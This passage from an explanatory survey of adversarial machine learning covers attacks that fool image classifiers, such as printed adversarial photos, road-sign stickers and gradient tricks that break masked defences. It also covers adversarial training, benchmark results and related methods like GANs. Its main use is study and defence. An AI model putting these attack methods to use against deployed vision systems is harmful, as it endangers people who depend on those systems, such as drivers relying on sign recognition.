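The one-step images were as effective on paper as on the computer. The least-likely-label attack, which was almost unbeatable on the computer, lost most of its effect, probably because it relies on finer detail, which printing and photography can destroy. An attacker who can choose which pictures to print may do better. When Kurakin and colleagues used only one-step images that had already fooled the network with high confidence, its accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1 per cent. The same selection made the least-likely-label attack less effective, and accuracy on those photographs rose to 87.5 per cent.

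In these experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Kurakin and colleagues also showed some of the printed pictures to a phone app that used a different model. The app mislabelled them, in one case calling a washing machine a "safe", but the researchers did not measure how often this happens.

They had not tried to keep their images effective when photographed, but other researchers did. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. They also describe a general way to make such attacks more robust, which is to optimise the perturbation over many simulated angles and viewpoints instead of a single image.

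### What counts as an adversarial example

People can see the stickers on the road sign but not the changes to the panda image. Whether both count as adversarial examples depends on the definition, and researchers have never agreed on one.

Goodfellow says that he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper with Szegedy, and that he therefore feels somewhat entitled to promote a definition. He prefers the one in the OpenAI post, which covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". In 2018 he pointed out three consequences of this wording.

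An adversarial example can involve a large change to a picture, or be made without an original picture. Goodfellow concedes that the 2013 paper used the term only for small changes, but says the term is now used differently.

Under Goodfellow's definition, the standard is correct behaviour, and human perception is only a guide to it. People make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, and he wants machines that are harder to fool than people. If someone alters a photograph of a husky until both a classifier and most people take it for a wolf, it can still be an adversarial example, because it is still a photograph of a husky.

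Finally, an input can count as an adversarial example even if the attack fails. If only successful attacks counted, every model would have an error rate of 100 per cent on adversarial examples, and nobody could use that rate to compare models. Kurakin and colleagues also call all their altered images adversarial, including the third or so that the network still classified correctly.

The guide by Vassilev and colleagues uses more than one wording. Its main text describes adversarial examples as "similar to the original sample", for instance by some measure of distance, and as changing the model's prediction to one that the attacker chooses. Its glossary leaves out similarity and asks only for a modified input that makes the model misclassify or misbehave. The definitions differ on three points:

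| Definition | Must there be an original input? | Must the result resemble it? | Must the model err? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI and Goodfellow | No | No | No |
| Vassilev and colleagues, main text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vassilev and colleagues, glossary | Yes | No | Yes |

Some researchers apply the resemblance requirement strictly. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* holds that images from the one-step method are not adversarial if people can see the change. That rule would exclude many of the digit images Goodfellow and colleagues used to introduce the method.

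### Three hard cases

Goodfellow counts his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as an adversarial example, even though it looks like an innocent failure, because he says he went out of his way to find a strange setting that would fool the model. The photograph does not fit the definition in the main text of the NIST guide, because he did not alter an existing picture, and a photograph of the same apple without the bag would probably differ in most of its pixels. It might fit the glossary's definition, if putting an apple in a bag counts as modifying an input.

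A stop sign with stickers on it satisfies Goodfellow's definition, since someone designed it to be misread and the right answer is still "stop". Whether it is similar to the original sign depends on the measure. The largest change to any one pixel is large where a black sticker covers white paint, but the number of changed pixels may be small. Vassilev and colleagues count such signs as adversarial examples, so by "similar" they cannot mean that people fail to notice the change. If the attacker covers the whole sign with a sack, a classifier that reports no stop sign is correct about the picture, so the sack is not an adversarial example under either definition, although it is just as dangerous to a driverless car.

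The definitions disagree most clearly about patterns that people cannot recognise as anything. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved such images over thousands of generations, keeping those that a network classified with high confidence. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet. Even when each image had to fool three networks at once, they found images with an average confidence of at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

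These patterns do not resemble any original, so the main text of the NIST guide excludes them. Goodfellow's later definition includes them, because someone designed them and the right response is to give no class a high probability. In 2014 he and his colleagues had treated them as a separate, related problem, which they called "rubbish class examples". They showed that such images need almost no design. When they fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits, it gave some digit a probability above one half in 98.35 per cent of cases.

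### Why the small-change setting is a toy game

Even if an adversarial example can be any input, most research allows only small changes to existing pictures. Goodfellow attributes this to the cost of labeling. To count a model's errors, researchers need to know the right answer for every input, and paying people to label the millions of new images an attacker may produce would be slow and expensive. If each new image is close enough to one with a known label, researchers can assume that the label still applies.

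On this view, ε should be as large as possible without altering the right answer, even if people can see the change, so that the test covers more of the inputs an attacker might use. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore use an ε of 0.25 on digits, but they needed a far smaller one to keep the panda looking untouched.

The labels are only as reliable as the measure of distance, as Goodfellow illustrates with digits. The closest pair of different digits he found by straight-line distance was a 4 and a 9, which were 2.83 apart. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel was 4.8 away from the clean 4, although it was still plainly a 4. A limit loose enough to allow the noise would also allow a 4 to turn into a 9. The largest change to any one pixel is a better measure in this case. It was 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 for any two different digits, because turning one digit into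 another means drawing or erasing ink. This is one reason so many experiments limit the change to each pixel.

Goodfellow calls the setting a "toy game" and compares it to the fruit fly in biology. It is useful for basic research because it is clear, takes few resources to run and is very hard for the defender to win. But he says it does not represent most practical security problems, because real attackers have no reason to obey the limit. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) make the same criticism in their survey *Adversarial Examples*. They point out that a machine does not distinguish large changes from small ones, and that often no person is watching. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more easily cover it or remove it.

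The limited evidence from real attacks supports them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples about which the detector was uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, and had not calculated gradients.

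Small changes matter to an attacker when people check the inputs, and Serban and colleagues allow that a less noticeable attack may keep working for longer. Small changes also matter to a designer who has no attacker in mind, since a worn sensor should not change a model's answers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) therefore suggests that researchers present defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning in general, and study more realistic threats when they want to claim improved security. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would win the toy game and also work on inputs that are hard to label. By 2018 the best defences were those designers had optimised directly for the game, and they did not work outside its limits.

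## How learning against an opponent differs from ordinary training

To build a defence for the game of small changes, designers alter what training minimises. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the examples as they come:

minimise over θ:  (1/m) Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The adversarial version lets an opponent change each input first, within a set limit, and lowers the average loss on the results:

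minimise over θ:  (1/m) Σᵢ max{ L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) : |δᵢ| ≤ ε }

Here δᵢ is the perturbation added to the i-th example, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. The defender chooses the parameters θ and the opponent chooses the perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formula central to research on defences. They trace formulas of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

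The adversarial formula still averages over examples and takes the worst case only within each one. A single picture that the model always gets wrong adds very little to that average, so the formula doesn't account for an opponent who finds one such picture and sends it a thousand times.

### Both losses on the toy image

For a dog picture with score z, the toy classifier's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The picture scores +2 when nobody has touched it and −3 after the attack with an ε of 0.05, so the two losses are:

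ordinary:  log(1 + e⁻²) = log 1.135 ≈ 0.13

under attack:  log(1 + e³) = log 21.09 ≈ 3.05

A model whose weights are all zero gives every picture a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 whatever the opponent does. The toy classifier is much better than this useless model by the ordinary measure but much worse by the adversarial one.

The model needs to use different evidence, because shrinking all its weights would still leave the attacked score negative. In a linear model, the opponent can lower the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. That sum is 100 for the toy classifier. Suppose that 100 of the pixels differ more strongly between dogs and cats, and that in the dog picture 50 of them have an average brightness of 0.7 and the other 50 an average of 0.3. A classifier that gives weights of +0.1 to the brighter 50 and −0.1 to the other 50, and ignores the remaining 9,900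 pixels, also gives the picture a score of +2. But the sizes of its weights add up to only 10, so the opponent can lower the score by only 0.5, to 1.5. The loss under attack is log(1 + e⁻¹·⁵), or about 0.20.

Both classifiers have an ordinary loss of 0.13 on this picture, so the ordinary formula gives no reason to prefer either. The adversarial formula strongly favours the one that uses 100 pixels. But that classifier may do worse on other untouched pictures, because it ignores 9,900 weak clues that could help when a dog is lying in an odd position or the strong pixels are in shadow.

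### The game, move by move

The formula describes one case of a more general game that Huang and colleagues set out in 2011:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm.
2. The attacker, who may know the algorithm, chooses a procedure for tampering with the training data and another for tampering with the data that the finished model will classify.
3. The defender gathers training data, which the attacker may have contaminated, and runs the algorithm on them to get a model.
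4. The model classifies new data, which the attacker may also have altered, and the players compare its answers with the correct labels.

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can only alter the inputs to the trained model. The formula by Mądry and colleagues describes this game, with the added rule that no pixel may change by more than ε. Huang and colleagues wrote their version for a model that learns once. If the defender retrains the model regularly, the attacker may also want to adapt the contamination of the training data from one round to the next.

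In this game the defender commits to an algorithm before the attacker chooses an attack. Goodfellow argues that the difficulty of the problem depends on this order. When the attacker has to move first, the defender can collect the attacks, label them correctly and train on them, and usually wins. His example is the text CAPTCHA, the distorted lettering websites use to keep out automated programs. Here the website is the attacker because it is trying to fool a neural network, and it has to show its puzzles before anyone trains a network to read them. Goodfellow dates the defeat of text CAPTCHAs to 2013.

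A known attack on the toy classifier is easy to counter. Suppose the opponent commits to using the perturbations worked out for the original weights, on dogs and cats alike. An attacked dog scores −3, and a cat that started at −2 scores +3. The defender can reverse the sign of every weight, so that attacked dogs score +3 and attacked cats −3. The loss is then only 0.05, lower than the original classifier's loss on untouched pictures. But if the opponent can respond, they only need to stop altering the pictures. An untouched dog scores −2 with the reversed weights, so the classifier labels it a cat.

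Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in real networks. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large ε learned to handle the narrow range of patterns that the one-step method produces, but they did poorly on unaltered pictures and had no resistance to attacks that took many steps.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the finished model, including its parameters, and so must move after the defender. Research on these attacks assumes this order even when the papers do not mention it. Goodfellow considers this order the main reason the problem remains unsolved. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point to another imbalance in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

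### What the attacker wants

In the formula, the attacker tries to raise exactly the quantity that the defender tries to lower, but Goodfellow notes that real opponents often want something else. Someone trying to get into a secure building by fooling its face recognition needs the system to mistake them for a person who is allowed in, not for another stranger. Huang and colleagues mention an unscrupulous business owner who wants a competitor's spam filter to block customers' orders and does not care how much spam gets through.

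The cautious choice for a defender is to assume exact opposition, in which the attacker gains from any error the model makes. If no permitted change can make the model err, then none can cause the particular error an intruder needs. However, the defender may give up ordinary accuracy to prevent mistakes that nobody would gain from causing. Assuming that the attacker needs one particular error is riskier, because a model that withstands attempts to produce one chosen wrong label may still fail when any wrong label will do.

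### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the formula almost literally, by attacking the model throughout its training. The version by Mądry and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. Take a small batch of labelled examples.
2. Move each one to a random point within the limit ε, then take k small steps that raise the model's current loss, staying within the limit.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the altered examples with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a small step the opposite way.
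4. Take the next batch and attack the updated model.

The attack in step 2, called projected gradient descent (PGD), is the repeated-step attack with a random starting point. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, the gradient at the worst altered input can be used to lower the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the worst input. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues offer experimental evidence that the method works anyway. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and for each picture the final losses were close together, with no outliers. A much worse input could still exist, but they concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients would have trouble finding it.

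Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. With ordinary training, their network labelled 95.2 per cent of untouched test pictures correctly. Adversarial training, using seven attack steps per batch, lowered that to 87.3 per cent. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1 per cent under a one-step attack and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack. Handwritten digits were easier. Even with a larger ε of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, accuracy was 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack they tried.

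Small networks that could learn the ordinary task well sometimes gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD. A boundary that keeps a margin around every example has to be more complicated than one that only separates the examples, and these networks were too small to represent it.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each attack step needs its own backward pass through the network. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) estimate in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that k attack steps make training take about k times as long. Their training on ImageNet took about six days with 53 graphics processors.

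Adversarial training also usually lowers ordinary accuracy, although Goodfellow notes slight improvements in some early experiments. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports results for the same three ImageNet networks trained both ways. Ordinary training gave accuracies between 80.4 and 82.7 per cent, and adversarial training lowered them by about 10 points.

The resistance also does not extend far beyond the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit classifier's accuracy fell sharply once ε slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Goodfellow reports that other researchers broke this classifier with attacks that limited the total change across all pixels instead of the largest change to any one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness, describes a larger test in which Dai and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths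 against 16 models. In the worst case, accuracy was lower than random guessing.

### When a defence hides the gradient

These accuracy figures depend on how good the attack is. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) explains that any attack gives only an upper bound on a model's accuracy against the strongest permitted attack, because a better attack may find more errors. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but in 2018 such proofs did not work for networks as large as those used on ImageNet.

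A defence can therefore look strong because it stops the model's gradient from leading the attacker to errors, even though the model still makes those errors on inputs close to ordinary ones. This is called gradient masking.

For example, suppose the toy classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before adding up the score. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the score, so nearly every slope is zero. The gradient attack therefore leaves the picture unchanged, and the classifier appears perfectly robust. But an attacker who ignores the rounding when calculating the slopes will darken and brighten the same pixels as before. If the brightness values are evenly spread, a change of 0.05 moves about half the pixels to the next tenth, so the average change after rounding is still 0.05 and the score still falls by about 5.

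Athalye and colleagues used this trick against real defences. They ran the picture through the defence as usual, but calculated the gradient as though the awkward step were a simpler, smooth one. For defences that hid the gradient by altering the input at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences passed the input through a network repeatedly until the gradient became too small or too large to use, so the researchers rewrote the calculation to avoid that loop.

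The 2018 paper "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers had claimed, without proof, that the defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of four of these to 0 per cent and of two others to 5 and 9 per cent. The seventh was still 55 per cent accurate on handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training did not hide its gradient, and its accuracy under attack was 47 per cent on CIFAR-10, close to the figure they had reported.

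Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a hidden gradient has made a test unreliable. A single-step attack may do more damage than one with many steps, or attacks without access to the model may do better than attacks with full access. Random guessing should not find errors that the gradient attack misses, and raising ε should make attacks more successful. With no limit on ε, every attack should succeed. Mądry and colleagues explain that if every pixel can change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. They cite a defence with a reported accuracy of 70 per cent at an ε of 0.7, a result that only a weak attack could have produced.

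### Adversarial logit pairing

In 2018 Goodfellow used a new defence, adversarial logit pairing, to work out when robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The method adds a penalty to adversarial training when the model gives different scores to a picture and its attacked copy. Kannan and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, reported that it raised accuracy under targeted white-box attack on ImageNet to 27.9 per cent, from 0.7 per cent with regular training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 72 per cent.

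If all errors are equally costly, a defence pays off when the share of inputs that are attacks is greater than

lost / (lost + gained)

where "lost" is the drop in accuracy on untouched inputs and "gained" is the rise in accuracy on attacked ones. Goodfellow put this share at about 7.1 per cent for adversarial logit pairing. That implies that the defence lost about one point of ordinary accuracy for every 13 points it gained under attack. The published figures suggest a higher price. Athalye and colleagues give 78.0 per cent as the ordinary accuracy of Inception v3, the network design that Kannan and colleagues used. On that basis the defence lost 6 points and gained 27.2, and the share comes out at about 18 per cent.

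Goodfellow warned that a smarter attack could change the result, and one appeared within weeks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. When the attack aimed for a chosen wrong label and could take up to 1,000 steps, it produced that label 98.6 per cent of the time, and only 0.6 per cent of the pictures still got the right label. When any wrong label would do, accuracy was 0.1 per cent. The defence had made the loss bumpier around each picture, which slowed the attack but did not stop it.

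The defence gains at most 0.6 points on attacks and loses 6 on other inputs, so it would improve results overall only if more than 90 per cent of inputs were attacks. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own published figures came from other, unreleased models.

Mosbach and colleagues then tested more versions of the method. On CIFAR-10, combining the pairing penalty with training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 7.3 to 10.5 per cent. On a smaller version of ImageNet, adding the penalty to training on attacked pictures alone raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4.2 points. They concluded that the method may help a little, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

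Mosbach and colleagues also examined logit squeezing, a related method that needs less computation. It penalises large scores and does not attack the model during training. Goodfellow had named it among the best methods of its kind and hoped that such indirect methods would work against more than one type of attack. On handwritten digits, it appeared to keep 70.6 per cent accuracy under the standard 40-step attack. With larger steps, more of them and 10,000 random starting points, the attack reduced its accuracy to 5.0 per cent. The same stronger attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 95.2 to 88.0 per cent.

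Even a reliable break-even share would rest on the assumption that the number of attacks is the same whichever model the designer installs. Goodfellow acknowledges that this may be wrong, because more vulnerable models may attract more attacks.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers now usually use AutoAttack to compare defences. It is a fixed set of three attacks that use the gradient and one that does not. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports results under AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such attacks to discourage designers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack.

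Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's models with the best models trained in the ordinary way. The table combines his figures with those on the leaderboard:

| Test | ε | Most robust model, untouched pictures | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, untouched pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
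| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten. In the ImageNet test, the attacker can make a change only half as large, so its robust accuracy is not comparable with the other two. The ImageNet figure may also be too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone and the model uses the MeanSparse method. On CIFAR-10, the best MeanSparse model scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack but 73.10 per cent once researchers used an attack that worked around a hidden gradient.

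Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. The leaderboard lists 44.04 per cent for the method of Mądry and colleagues, 66.56 per cent for the best model from March 2021, and 73.71 per cent for the current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The leading model trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. In July 2026 Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024, so a better one may exist elsewhere. Four published defences near the bottom keep less than 2 per cent accuracy.

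The current leader's loss of ordinary accuracy depends on which network it is compared with. The leaderboard includes one normally trained network, which labels 94.78 per cent of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and none under attack. The leader is only 1.1 points behind it on untouched pictures, but that network is smaller and was trained without the extra images. The leader is almost 6 points behind the best normally trained model.

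Bunzel tried to separate the effect of robustness on accuracy from that of network design by comparing each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design. Where he had a figure for exactly the same design, the average drop in accuracy ranged from 4.0 points on an easier CIFAR-10 test to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. These are estimates, because some of his figures for ordinary models came from other researchers' papers, with different training methods. In two cases, a robust model scored about 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

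### Noise, augmentation and natural change

Training against an opponent resembles several ordinary ways of preparing a model for unseen inputs, except that the opponent's changes to the inputs depend on the model.

A model can be very reliable under random noise and still fail under attack, because the loss under noise is an average over random perturbations, while the loss under attack comes from the worst one. For example, randomly changing each pixel of a toy picture up or down by 0.05 leaves the average loss at 0.13, but an attack within the same limit raises the loss to 3.05.

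Training with noise may still provide some protection. Kannan and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on attacked handwritten digits from nearly zero to about 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. They used the same 40-step attack that had made logit squeezing look strong, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs. Adversarial training also adds altered copies, and the code for the two can look similar. But adversarial training computes its alterations from the model's current weights, so the altered copy of a photograph changes as the model learns, whereas a mirrored copy stays the same. Kannan and colleagues tested mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of pictures and their labels. An ImageNet network trained this way was only 0.1 per cent accurate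 under attack.

Athalye and colleagues describe a case in between. Na and colleagues attacked one network, saved the altered pictures, and added them to the training set of a second network. Because these adversarial examples were made against the first network and stayed fixed while the second trained, they worked much like any other augmentation. The second network also trained against fresh one-step attacks. Under attack, it kept 15 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent against changes twice as large.

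Natural changes in the data can also cause many errors, because they break the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A camera may get dirty, or users may start sending drawings instead of photographs. Researchers usually test for such changes separately from attacks. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), for example, measures accuracy under a 40-step attack on ImageNet, then tests for changes in the data on other versions of ImageNet, including one made up of sketches.

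A designer who expects fog can collect foggy pictures, train a model on some and hold back the rest as a test set. The model's average performance on the test set is a fair estimate of how it will do in similar fog, because the weather does not depend on which model is in use. Testing on pictures altered by an attacker does not give a fair estimate of performance under later attacks, because the attacker can examine the new model and choose different changes.

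## Other methods called adversarial

Designers often deliberately build an opponent that adapts to a model, and several of the resulting methods have "adversarial" in their names. In a 2018 talk called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Goodfellow used the field's name for any method in which two or more players each adapt their parameters to lower their own loss. Some of these conflicts are real, such as the one between spammers and spam detectors. He called others "contrived" because a designer sets two models against each other for a useful side effect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) had already listed board games, image generators and spam filters as "adversarial situations".

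This usage groups methods by their mathematics. Ordinary training tries to minimize a single loss. In a game, each player has its own loss, and the solution is an equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own parameters. Vassilev and colleagues instead define the field by its purpose, so a method that uses an artificial opponent belongs only if it helps an attacker or a defender. Adversarial training qualifies because its artificial attacks prepare a model for real ones.

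### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a method of training a neural network to produce new data, such as pictures, that resemble a collection of real examples. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it. The method uses two networks. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The discriminator, D, receives a picture and estimates the probability that it is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks play this game:

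min over G, max over D:  V = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

Here x is a real picture, and E is an average over real pictures in the first term and over random numbers in the second. V is high when the discriminator gives real pictures probabilities near 1 and generated pictures probabilities near 0.

The discriminator is an ordinary two-class classifier trained on equal numbers of real pictures, labeled 1, and generated pictures, labeled 0. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, points out that its loss is the standard one for such a classifier. If the discriminator gives every real picture a probability of 0.9 and every generated picture 0.2, then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33, and the average loss per picture is half the size of V, about 0.16.

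Training alternates between changing the discriminator's parameters to raise V and changing the generator's parameters to lower it. The generator never receives a real picture. It learns from a gradient that passes back through the discriminator and shows how each pixel of a fake would have to change for the discriminator to give the picture a higher probability of being real.

For any fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best possible discriminator:

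D(x) = p_real(x) / ( p_real(x) + p_generated(x) )

If a kind of picture is three times as common among the real pictures as among the generated ones, the best discriminator gives it a 0.75 probability of being real. Ideal training ends when the generator matches the real data exactly. The best discriminator then gives every picture a probability of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and its average loss is 0.69, the same as that of a classifier whose weights are all zero. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it does not cover real networks, as the paper acknowledges. Only the generator is needed to make pictures after training (*Image Generation Models*, 2026).

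In practice, the formula gives the generator little to learn from early in training, when its pictures are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. If the discriminator gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, a slight rise in the score behind that probability lowers log(1 − D) at a rate of only 0.01 but raises log D at a rate of 0.99. Designers therefore often train the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. The two players' losses then no longer add up to zero, so the NIST glossary's description of a GAN as a zero-sum game fits only the original formula.

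"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) calls the discriminator the "adversary", but the discriminator changes only its own parameters during training. It cannot alter the training data or the generator's input. The generator looks more like an attacker, since it makes inputs to fool a classifier. However, the designer built that classifier to be fooled in the end, and nobody relies on its answers. Goodfellow adds that the discriminator could equally count as a teacher, because it passes on to the generator everything it has learned about how real and generated pictures differ.

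Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that people were already confusing generative adversarial networks (GANs) with adversarial examples. Making an adversarial example does not produce a generative model. They saw one connection between the two. A classifier can confidently recognise a class in a picture that looks nothing like it, so training a generator against a classifier could be inefficient.

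The confusion persists in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which begins its review of defences with GANs, although the method it describes does not protect any model. Attackers can target a GAN, as they can any trained model, and researchers can use one to build an attack or a defence, but training a GAN is not itself an attack or a defence.

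### Discriminative, discriminator and adversarial

Newcomers often confuse "discriminative", "discriminator", and "adversarial". "Discriminative" describes a model that learns only to separate classes. "Discriminator" is the role of one network in a GAN. "Adversarial" describes a conflict between two sides, whatever kind of model each uses.

The toy classifier of dogs and cats is discriminative, but it is not a discriminator and was trained without an opponent. If somebody alters a dog picture to fool it, the situation becomes adversarial, but the classifier is still not a discriminator. In a GAN, both networks learn adversarially, but only the discriminator is discriminative.

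### Domain-adversarial and virtual adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training is meant for natural changes in the data. A designer may have labelled examples from one source, such as computer-drawn digits, and only unlabelled examples from the source that matters, such as photographs of house numbers. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide a network into three parts. The early layers turn a picture into features, a label predictor uses those features to name the digit, and a domain classifier uses them to guess which source the picture came from. The domain classifier lowers its own loss in the usual way, while the early layers minimise

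label loss − λ × domain loss

where λ sets how much the second term matters. The minus sign makes the early layers remove whatever gives the source away, so that the label predictor has to rely on features common to both sources. To implement this, Ganin and colleagues reverse the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the early layers.

"Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks" describes a network trained on about 500,000 digit images drawn from computer fonts and tested on house numbers. The method closed almost 80 per cent of the accuracy gap between training on the drawn digits alone and training on labelled photographs. It helped less with product reviews, where it beat an ordinary network on nine of twelve pairs of product types, by at most 2.2 percentage points. The adversary is the domain classifier, which is part of the same system and can change only its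 own parameters. Nobody is attacking the system, and the method does not look for worst-case inputs.

Virtual adversarial training looks for adversarial perturbations, but for a purpose other than defence. Adversarial training needs each picture's correct label to compute its attack. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) instead finds the small perturbation that most changes the model's current output, whether or not that output is right, and penalises the model for the size of the change. The model's own prediction serves as a "virtual" label, so the method also works on unlabelled pictures.

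Adversarial training and virtual adversarial training can push a score in opposite directions. Suppose the toy classifier wrongly gives a picture of a cat a score of +2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for "dog". Adversarial training uses the correct label, "cat", so its attack raises the score further. Virtual adversarial training uses only the model's predicted probability, and lowers the score because that changes the probability most.

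Miyato and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary test pictures when few training pictures have labels, and they reported the best results at the time on house numbers and CIFAR-10. Their method assumes that similar inputs usually have similar labels. The opponent is a calculation that may change each input within a limit, as in the field's toy game, but it does not represent an attacker.

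### Self-play and adversarial sequences

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or earlier versions of itself, and adjusts its parameters according to who wins. The opponent improves as the program does, so it stays a useful test. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi to a superhuman level this way, without records of human games. The opponent may make any legal move, but it can't tamper with the program or its view of the board.

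Wu and colleagues mainly review attacks on programs that learn by trial and error. These attacks interfere with what the program observes, the rewards it learns from, the actions it takes, its environment or its learned strategy. Legal moves can also be part of an attack. For example, someone could search a trained Go program for strange positions that it misjudges, then play towards them. That would count as an attack because it exploits what the program learned, whereas winning by playing better Go would not.

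In online learning, a learner makes one prediction at a time and sees the right answer after each. Much of the theory allows an adversary to choose the inputs and answers, and to know the algorithm but not its random choices. No learner is guaranteed to make few errors under these conditions, so the theory measures regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single rule from a fixed list, chosen in hindsight.

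One standard algorithm gives each rule on the list a weight, reduces the weights of rules that do badly, and chooses a rule at random in proportion to the weights. If the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, and the designer sets the size of the reductions well, then with N rules and T rounds

expected regret ≤ √( T × ln N / 2 )

With 10 rules and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 107 extra errors, or roughly one per hundred rounds. If even the best rule does badly, the learner will too.

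The adversary in this theory usually represents anything unpredictable, such as the weather or market prices, just as the malicious errors that Kearns and Li studied could represent faulty equipment. The theory applies directly to adversarial machine learning when a real opponent chooses the sequence, such as a spammer who reacts to a filter that learns from every message.

### Attacks that use a generative network

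A GAN can also be part of an attack. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, built one called AdvGAN. Its generator takes an ordinary picture and produces a perturbation for it, and its discriminator tries to tell the altered pictures from unaltered ones. A third network is the target, a classifier that has already finished training. The generator minimises

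L = L_adv + α × L_GAN + β × L_hinge

The first term is low when the target outputs the label the attacker chose. The second is low when the discriminator classifies altered pictures as originals, and the third penalises perturbations above a set size. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms. Even within this paper "adversarial" has two meanings, because Xiao and colleagues call L_GAN the "adversarial loss" but use the subscript "adv" for the first term, which measures success against the target.

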